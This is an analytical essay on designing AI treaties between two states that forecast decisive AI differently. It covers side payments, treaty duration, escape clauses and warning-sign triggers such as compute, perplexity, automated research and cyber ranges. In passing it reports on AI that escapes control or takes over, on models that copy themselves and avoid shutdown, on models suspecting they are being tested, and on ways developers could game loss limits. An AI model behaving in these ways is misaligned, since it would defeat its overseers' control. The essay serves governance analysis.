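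A deal between people with different forecasts can still be sound. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it a 30% chance, but he is willing to supply the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would gain on average at any probability of success above one in six, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

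Gilboa and colleagues propose a test with two conditions. Everyone the deal affects must prefer it according to their own forecast. There must also be some probability that would lead them all to prefer the deal if they all believed it. Nobody has to actually believe that probability, and it need not lie between their forecasts. An outsider can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes, which helps when governments hide their forecasts. But the outsider must know how much each outcome is worth to each party, which governments may hide as well.

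### The test applied to F and S

The light-first treaty passes the test when r is 0.9, compliance is full and false alarms occur in 5% of non-decisive cases. If both states assigned the same probability p to AI being decisive, each would expect to lose 1.45 + 17.65p under the treaty and 5 + 60p without it, so the treaty is better for both at every value of p.

The strict-first treaty also passes, although part of it is a bet. Suppose F pays S 2.5 at signature for accepting strict inspection. The states might instead agree that F pays 3 at the end if AI has not proved decisive.

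| Change | Shared probabilities of decisive AI at which both gain |
|---|---|
| From no treaty to light-first with r = 0.9 | All |
| From no treaty to strict-first, with F paying 2.5 at signature | Above 12.5% |
| From no treaty to strict-first, with F paying 3 at the end if AI has not proved decisive | Above about 12.7% |
| From paying 2.5 at signature to paying 3 at the end if AI has not proved decisive | None |

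Both states would like the change in the last row, assuming F keeps its promise. F gives itself an even chance of having to pay, so it expects the new payment to cost 1.5, while S expects to receive 2.85. But at any shared probability above one in six, F gains and S loses, and below one in six the reverse is true. The change makes neither state safer and amounts to the same bet as the oil bet, attached to an inspection treaty.

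Passing the test is not a strong recommendation for a treaty. If S's 5% forecast is right, the two states lose a total of 20 under strict inspection, compared with 16 without a treaty. S signs because F's payment more than covers S's share of the extra loss, so S thinks F is paying for a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues mention a stricter test, which requires every party to gain by every party's forecast. Light-first with r at 0.9 also passes this test. Strict-first with a payment of 2.5 fails it, because by S's forecast F would lose 12.5 under the treaty and only 8 without one.

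Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test might also be too strict when the parties do not reason from precise probabilities. Many governments would presumably say that they have no exact probability that AI will be decisive, and they might have good reasons for a deal that no single probability can justify.

A bet can also go unnoticed inside a larger deal. Suppose F and S add a side bet on decisive AI to the light-first treaty. At the shared probability that makes the side bet fair, both states would still gain from the inspection. The package would therefore pass the test however large the bet's stakes were, at least for states that judge outcomes by their expected value. Negotiators would learn more by testing each term separately.

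Unlike inspection, a payment that depends on decisive AI prevents none of the harm. It only moves money between the states, unless it insures one of them against a loss that the other can bear more easily. F and S would lose little by leaving it out. If F paid at signature instead, S would have less reason to wonder what F knew about the chance of having to pay.

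## Agreeing on the same terms for different reasons

If F and S can leave out the payment, they might leave out the rest of the bet too. They could sign one set of inspection rules that applies whether or not AI proves decisive, keep the treaty short, and revise the rules as evidence arrives. Neither government would have to state how likely it thinks AI is to be decisive.

The middle level of inspection in the worked bargain was already such a treaty. It cost 5 and cut the loss from decisive AI to 50. A state that assigns probability p to decisive AI expects to lose 5 + 50p under this treaty and 5 + 60p without one, so it gains at any probability above zero. F and S could therefore sign without comparing forecasts. But S gains only 0.5 and would refuse if inspection cost more than 5.5, while F would accept a cost of up to 10.

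### Agreement without a shared theory

Judges who disagree about liberty, equality and much else still regularly decide cases together. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, attributes this to incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle on a result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper principles open. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

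Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particulars. Agreement on general principles is often easier to reach, but it leaves somebody else to settle the dispute. Legislators who can't agree how strict a regulation should be may require it to be "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety", and an agency then has to decide what that means. Similarly, a treaty that promised "appropriate verification" would leave the dispute between F and S to the inspectors, while one that allowed six visits a year to each declared data centre would settle it.

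States that disagree about AI can use precedent to set a treaty's numerical terms. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's explanation that the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice because there were good arguments for incompatible rankings of crimes. Negotiators might likewise borrow notice periods and visit quotas from nuclear inspections instead of deriving them from an estimate of how likely AI is to be decisive.

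The analogy with courts is loose, though. Judges have to decide the case in front of them, whereas a state can walk away. The supporters of the species law also agree on the rule itself, while F and S disagree about how much detection they need. In the detection model, F needed inspectors to catch 93% of violations and S needed 60%. Sunstein's example of a speed limit fits them better. People accept a limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of punishment, and some of them would presumably have chosen 50 or 70.

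S might also want inspection for its own reasons. In the worked example, it rejected strict inspection because the treaty would have left it 2 worse off than no treaty. If inspectors also prevented accidents, model theft or cyberattacks, and S valued that protection at more than 2, it would sign the strict treaty without changing its forecast.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to the divide in AI policy between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both groups could support measures against AI-enabled disinformation, for example, and people from both had already worked together on regulating military AI. The disagreement between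 F and S is plausibly intractable, but S might deny that they share an urgent problem. Stix and Maas concede that their own case rests on a judgement of urgency that others could contest.

They also warn that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out when the terms will stop suiting one side. S might welcome inspectors who look for ordinary safety faults but object the first time they search for a hidden training run. Signing early can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which settles no policy and discourages people from arguing about the principle.

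### What two camps of forecasters agree on

People with forecasts much like F's and S's have tried to find common terms. In April 2025, *AI 2027* described a future in which AI transforms the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, predicted gradual change, as with electricity and the internet. In November, writers from both camps listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

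Five of the points are mainly forecasts. For instance, both camps think that AI able to do virtually everything humans do will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would not be normal if such AI arrived within the next decade. The other six concern safety and policy. They include keeping AI from controlling critical systems, independent audits of models during and after training, and more technical expertise in government.

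None of the eleven points mentions a treaty or gives one state a right to inspect another. Audits are the closest to inspection, and a state with competent auditors would at least have records for foreign inspectors to check. The last point, that rapid gains in secret could be catastrophic, is closest to F's fear. Both camps want information about new capabilities to pass quickly from companies to the public, even though the Normal Technology writers doubt that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. S could accept that principle too. But admitting a rival's inspectors to a data centre is a much greater sacrifice than publishing safety reports, and unlike rival states, none of these writers could gain power over the others by breaking the agreement.

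The list is better evidence that policies can stay the same when forecasts change. Between April and November, three of the *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates for such AI from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. Nobody had to reconsider their recommendations, because the recommendations did not depend on those dates. The camps also did not have to compromise between their views. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from the sceptical side, has a section on why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

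Both camps still want to know which future is coming and are developing metrics to tell the two apart. A treaty could use such metrics as triggers or as evidence at a scheduled review.

### Short treaties and ways out

Treaties usually give states some way to reconsider. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, describes a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a limited duration, as do more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. A later chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), reports that 70% of the sample have withdrawal provisions and 19% have escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations temporarily. Only 13 agreements have no time limit, no escape clause and no right to withdraw.

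*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) argues that states often sign agreements without knowing who will gain most. In the paper's model, they operate the agreement for a while, learn how it divides the gains, and then renegotiate. The more uncertain the division, the more they want a short term. Renegotiation is less valuable when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties struggle to learn how well it is working.

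The main case study is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union argued with the non-nuclear states over how long it should last, and conceded an initial term of 25 years. This gave the states that would have to forgo the weapons and admit inspectors a chance to reconsider, which is roughly what S would want. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely.

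*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements. As predicted, states used limited durations more when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less when such provisions were more burdensome. The 2016 book makes the stronger claim that a limited duration is necessary for agreement when uncertainty is high. The evidence for that is less direct, since the sample contains only agreements that entered into force and leaves out failed negotiations.

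A short term would help F and S more simply, by reducing the burden of strict inspection. In the worked bargain, the full ten years left S 2 worse off than no treaty. If the treaty lapsed after five years and its burden were spread evenly over time, S would be only about 1 worse off, and F could win S's signature with half the payment. A modest first treaty might also improve the next one. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that theories of treaty design have neglected partners' existing agreements with each other, and that past successes should influence new terms.

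*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models escape clauses in an agreement between two identical countries. The countries first negotiate a penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers in each period. Domestic shocks change how hard firms press for protection. A government under extreme pressure can raise its barriers, accept the penalty and return to cooperation afterwards. Its partner tolerates this because it may need the same relief one day. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too high, they leave the agreement after a severe shock. A moderate penalty makes the agreement more durable and easier to conclude.

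F and S would struggle to find a moderate penalty. In the detection model, successful cheating gained a state 1 if AI was an ordinary technology and 100 if it was decisive. A penalty of 5 would stop a state from barring inspectors for trivial reasons, but a state that expected to gain 100 would readily accept it, and might never need its partner's tolerance again. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, had no escape clause.

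Rosendorff and Milner also thought that states used expiry dates and planned renegotiation less than escape clauses, because those provisions are more burdensome. Koremenos's sample suggests the opposite for treaties in general, though escape clauses are standard in trade. Both lines of research agree that flexibility helps states sign when they do not know what is coming, which is more important for F and S. But in Rosendorff and Milner's model both governments are equally uninformed about the future, and in Koremenos's the parties resolve their uncertainty through experience. Neither model covers governments that are confident in opposite forecasts.

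### A five-year limit on training

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, presented in July 2026, that combines several of these devices. It would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some less capable states stay outside, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Signatories would therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. Models would keep improving under the limit, because developers could still find better data and algorithms.

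Over the five years, a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising the limit in gradual steps. The conditions would have to address preparedness for AI that escapes human control, for catastrophic misuse and for catastrophic changes in society. All parties would have to accept them, although in one variant approval by a chosen group would be enough.

Finke allows withdrawal at four months' notice mainly because a state outside the treaty might catch up, and would leave the clause out if no outside state could catch up. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined in *Exit, No Exit*, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

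None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes criteria for ending the agreement entirely, so Finke models the proposal on the ozone treaties. States committed to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and agreed on binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The restrictions would apply immediately, and the states would decide later how to relax them.

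S would have little reason to sign the agreement Finke proposes. Finke assumes that the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as governments considered nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they hold similar beliefs about AI's economic benefits. Some signatories may fear AI more than others, but the proposal assumes they share enough fear to justify limiting everyone's training, and F and S do not.

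If S did sign, it could end the treaty at the deadline by withholding consent to the optional two-year extension. If the limit instead stayed in force until both states agreed to lift it, F could keep it in place indefinitely. F and S would therefore have to choose what happens when they fail to agree, and each would want a different default because of the differing forecasts they had meant to set aside.

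### Talks after one side takes the lead

Scheduled reviews work best if AI develops slowly. If a three-month takeoff begins at a random moment in a five-year term, there is a 95% chance that it will end before the term does. Even with annual reviews, there is a 75% chance that it will begin and end between two reviews. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several revisions. A plan to sign now and adjust later therefore depends more on S's forecast than it appears to.

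Years without decisive AI may not bring the states' forecasts closer together. Finke expects beliefs about the risks to converge as the risks become more apparent. But if each state thinks the yearly chance of decisive AI is constant, then after five years without it, F will still put the chance over the next ten years at 50%, and S will still put it at 5%.

The problem is harder when the evidence is clear and one state is ahead. Suppose both states are now certain that AI will be decisive. As in the earlier example of a race, the winner loses 10 without a treaty and the loser loses 120. Each would lose 10 under strict inspection, so both would still gain from it if the state that is ahead could yet lose the race, but the state that is behind would gain much more.

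| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected loss without a treaty | Follower's expected loss without a treaty | Payment to the leader that splits the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 70% | 43 | 87 | 22 |
| 90% | 21 | 109 | 44 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning could ask for 44, more than four times what inspection costs it. The follower might be unable to pay that, or the leader might not believe the follower's promise to pay. If the winner gained 30 instead of losing 10, the same leader would expect to gain 15 without a treaty, and would need a payment of 25 to break even under strict inspection.

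With a contingent provision, the states settle these terms while they are still in the first row. Without one, they would have to amend the treaty later, and the leader could reject the amendment without breaking a promise. The leader may still refuse to carry out terms it has already accepted, because of the commitment problem. But to keep out inspectors whom the treaty already admits, it would have to violate the treaty openly, and other states could respond with sanctions. That may not stop a leader that is close to a decisive advantage, but it could restrain one that is still unsure of winning.

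### Terms that fit the wrong future

The case for waiting is that negotiators know least at the start. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If so, a trigger set at a fixed amount of computation will soon be out of date, because two years after signature a laboratory could reach the same capability with a ninth of the computation. A capability test might also become outdated if developers built dangerous systems of a kind that the test's designers had not imagined. Finke argues that a few years under restrictions would show how the restrictions affect safety research, which would help the parties write more accurate conditions.

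With bad triggers, F would eventually lose its reason to stay. Suppose the timely-warning rate starts at 0.9 and falls by a fifth each year as the trigger ages. Shortly after the fourth year, it drops below 0.36, the lowest rate at which F would sign even with full compliance, so F would be relying on a treaty it would no longer accept.

F and S could reduce this problem by fixing the inspectors' powers when they sign the treaty and later revising only the test that brings those powers into force. They would still need a default rule for when they can't agree on a revision. If the old test applied until both states accepted a new one, a leading state that had found a way around the test could block the update. If strict inspection began whenever they failed to agree, F could trigger it by rejecting every proposal.

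A schedule would be harder to exploit. The treaty might cut the computing threshold to a third of its previous level each year unless both states agreed otherwise, and they would adopt that rule before either knew who would be ahead. If algorithms improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, S would have more false alarms, and if they improved faster, F would get its warnings late.

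## Would a warning sign come in time?

A trigger protects F only if strict inspection is working before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that meets the treaty's test. The treaty's officials need time a to find out, time b to rule that the trigger has fired, and time c to get strict inspection working. If the leader needs time T to turn that model into a decisive advantage, the warning is timely when

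a + b + c < T.

r is the share of decisive cases in which this holds. F and S can shorten the left side by preparing. T depends mostly on the technology, but also on which capability the treaty names, since naming a less advanced capability leaves more time.

### Two timetables

| Step | Prepared states | Unprepared states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out that a model has met the test | 30 days | 90 days |
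| Ruling that the trigger has fired | 14 days | 60 days |
| Getting strict inspection working | 30 days | 120 days |
| Total | 74 days | 270 days |

These figures are assumptions. The prepared states test unreleased models every month, give a panel two weeks to rule, and keep inspectors and monitoring devices ready. The unprepared states test only released models, argue for two months about the results, and then take the 120 days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for moving chips into declared facilities.

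If T is six months (about 182 days), the prepared states finish 108 days early and the unprepared states finish 88 days late.

F does not know T. Suppose F thinks that in decisive cases T is one month with probability 10%, and three months, six months or a year with probability 30% each. Then r is 0.9 for prepared states. For unprepared states it is 0.3, which is too low for F to sign. The prepared states have little room for error, because a three-week delay would push their total time just past three months and cut r to 0.6.

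Waiting until a model's release could realistically delay a warning by ninety days. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives internal figures from Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to a Chinese account of these figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's strongest released model in early December scored 179.4 on an index that combines many tests. An internal model from September had already scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3.

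Thirty days for inspection to start working is optimistic. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons let inspections begin 60 days after it took effect in 2011, even though the United States and Russia already had years of practice. AI inspectors would also need equipment that may not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but says that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. F and S would have to finish building and testing them during light inspection. If they left this until the trigger fired, c could be years.

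### How much time a takeoff would leave

Forecasters have published more about T, although they usually predict when AI will pass a milestone, not how long a treaty's members would have to respond. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that actual progress on numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

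The same group has since become much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a treaty's provisions took effect only at the first milestone, states might have only months before the second.

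Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, although it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance.

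*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that one median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. Forecasts can move this far while diplomats are still arranging a meeting. F and S would therefore do better to agree on a maximum response time and rehearse meeting it than to base the treaty on a forecast of T.

Others who saw the METR report reacted less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and noted that many sceptics remained. But Mowshowitz also relayed a warning from Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

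The disagreement is partly about whether better software can sustain a takeoff when the supply of chips grows slowly. Some improvements to training methods help little in small experiments but a great deal in large runs. If most progress comes from such improvements, researchers cannot keep making AI more efficient without more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but probably small, and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, F and S would be estimating T without the best evidence.

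T could also be longer than these forecasts imply. A leader with superintelligent AI would still have to use it to gain power over a nuclear-armed rival, which might require building new weapons or finding the rival's submarines. If a trigger fired at full coding automation, even the unprepared states would have 95 days to spare if T were a year, but they would be late if T were six months.

### Training computation

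The computation used to train a model is the easiest warning sign to check, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, without reading any code. Laws in California and New York already use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models need the closest attention.

That threshold is now too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A treaty that tightened only at 10^26 would have missed them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run.

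Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, a tenfold cut. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', so the company does not seem to be arguing for its own advantage. But if algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's draft assumes, the cut will keep the threshold up to date for only about two years.

On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worried that the disclosure undermines any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. One reply was that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Even a run of exactly that size would occupy about 8,000 H100 chips for a year at 40% of their peak speed. Those chips would cost about $250 million at the price MIRI gives, and a treaty that required states to declare their chips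 should cover a cluster that large. So states can still rely on computation to decide where inspectors should look, even if it is a poor way to decide when strict inspection should start.

### Text prediction

OpenAI has proposed a sign closer to capability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so lower is better.

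Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the first version of OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, from Jakub Pachocki. A week later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Their proposal resembles a contingent provision, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

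Perplexity has an advantage for a treaty that depends on early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In this second stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions. Inspectors could therefore start work before the model was finished. Pachocki also argues that perplexity can reveal a growing ability before anyone has devised a test for that ability.

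Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show that these gains can be large.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

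A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. This seems the most damaging objection for F, because a rival could approach a decisive advantage while its models' loss hardly changed.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the final product, either by changing how they finish the first stage of training or by training the model partly for some other objective. Customers don't pay for a good loss figure, so a worse one wouldn't lose a company sales. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch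 subtler ones. F and S would then need something close to strict inspection to find out whether strict inspection should begin.

The third objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push laboratories to rely more on the second, which Kaplan considers riskier. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, those built on stronger first-stage models misbehaved less. Misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. He also concedes that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This dispute is about safety more than warning time, but neither state would want a treaty that made its own models less reliable.

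Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits would be better than nothing, and that a third party could fairly easily build a shared text for measuring perplexity. Each company now uses its own text. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for its latest public model and Anthropic reports 0.237 for its own, but the figures come from different text, so nobody can tell from them which company is ahead.

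The loss has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. If negotiators in 2025 had set a limit 0.05 below the best model's loss, they would have expected it to last more than two years. At the new rate, it would have lasted about four months. Overall capability scores have accelerated much less, which suggests that F and S could not convert a given fall in loss into a fixed amount of remaining time.

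### Automated research

The warning sign closest to what F fears is AI doing AI research. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

OpenAI has published figures that a treaty could use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate for the shorter tasks will reach 90% around the end of 2027 if it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, or in early 2028 if the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set March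 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which fits either calculation.

Success rates varied widely around the average, however. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central. The mix of tasks may also change, since researchers are handing over more complex work as the agents improve. The average success rate could then stay flat while AI took over more of the research. A laboratory that wanted to avoid inspection could also keep the rate flat by giving its agents harder tasks.

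Google DeepMind has given seemingly conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the laboratory had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements may be true if AI's help was large but replaced other sources of progress, or if much changed between the two statements. A panel deciding whether AI was "substantially accelerating research" could have used either statement to justify its ruling. Its task would be easier if the treaty named a quantity, such as the share of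 code changes that people still steer or contribute to.

Even a named quantity is of little use to a rival who can't check it. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. S would be more reluctant to admit F's inspectors than Anthropic was to invite in an American evaluator, and F would be more reluctant to accept conclusions without the evidence.

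Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If laboratories in both countries did this for a few years before anything depended on the figures, F and S would at least have a baseline and less reason to suspect that a rival had invented its numbers after the trigger was set.

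### Cyberattack

Governments can test a model's skill at cyberattack themselves instead of relying on a company's account of its own research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with simulated company networks called ranges. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's small, weakly defended range for the first time, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

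The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way. But a state that wanted to attack a rival would presumably switch off the safeguards too. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The jump from no successes to success in every run is the worrying part for a trigger. Negotiators might have planned to start strict inspection when a model succeeded in a quarter of its runs, assuming that rates of half and then three-quarters would follow. None of the models tested had these intermediate rates. A harder range would have the same problem if the next model solved it every time.

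An easier range could have given an earlier warning. If F and S had used the one that was beaten in April, they would have had up to eight months before the harder one was beaten. That is more than enough for the prepared states, which needed 74 days, but not for the unprepared states, which needed 270. But beating a small simulated network is far from disabling a nuclear power's forces, so S would call the April result a false alarm, and might be right.

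Test designers may also run out of harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing models partly by showing what the models cannot do, which is difficult once they pass every test. One of its suggestions is to use problems that nobody has solved. A treaty could also use an unsolved problem as its warning sign, but a solution might come suddenly and would be weak evidence of power over other states.

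Using two signs would help. Suppose each gives timely warning in 60% of decisive cases and false alarms in 5% of the others, and strict inspection begins when either one fires. If the signs are independent, r rises to 0.84 and false alarms rise to about 10%. In the worked bargain, this saves F about 10.7 and S about 0.7, so both would add the second sign. Real signs would overlap, though, so the second would catch fewer additional cases. None of the signs would detect a secret laboratory, and in a very fast takeoff they might all come too late.

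### Whether optimists and pessimists would accept the same sign

As Karnofsky argued, if-then commitments can appeal to people with different forecasts. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations. People with different forecasts may also disagree about what crossing the threshold means.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signs that would bring such people closer together. It paired experts worried about AI with sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The 22 participants discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change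 their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

That average includes futures in which the evaluator finds nothing, so a positive finding might shift people's views more. The two groups were also closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing humanity severe harm and the worried group gave it 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed, like the dispute between F and S. The institute has since set up a panel that repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters. The results should show whether their forecasts converge as evidence arrives, but the surveys do not involve opponents looking for a warning sign they both accept.

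F and S don't need to converge that much. In the worked bargain, S prefers strict to light inspection once it puts the chance of decisive AI above 9%. If S starts at 5%, it will reach that threshold after seeing a sign that it thinks is about 1.9 times as likely if decisive AI is coming as if it isn't. For a government that starts at 0.12%, the sign would have to be about 80 times as likely, and probably no test available today could persuade it. It might still comply to protect its reputation, even though it considered strict inspection pointless.

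Recent experience may have made sceptics easier to persuade. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

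This record favours F's forecast over S's, but it doesn't show that AI will be decisive, since progress on tests can be fast while power spreads widely. It is stronger evidence against triggers that are meant to fire late. If negotiators had chosen a score of 50% on that benchmark as a late trigger, it would have fired well before even Todd expected.

### The pandemic bonds

S would probably hold out for a trigger that almost never fired by mistake. Investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds got such a trigger. The bank sold the bonds in 2017 to insure the world's poorest countries against epidemics. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money to those countries if an outbreak met the contract's conditions. For a coronavirus, twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began, deaths had to reach set levels in more than one country, and the number of cases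 still had to be growing.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called it a pandemic on 11 March. The firm that calculated payouts on the bonds and related contracts confirmed only on 17 April that the outbreak had met the conditions, by which time the disease had killed well over 100,000 people. The bonds and contracts then paid out about $196 million. They had paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people there, because too few people died in any second country.

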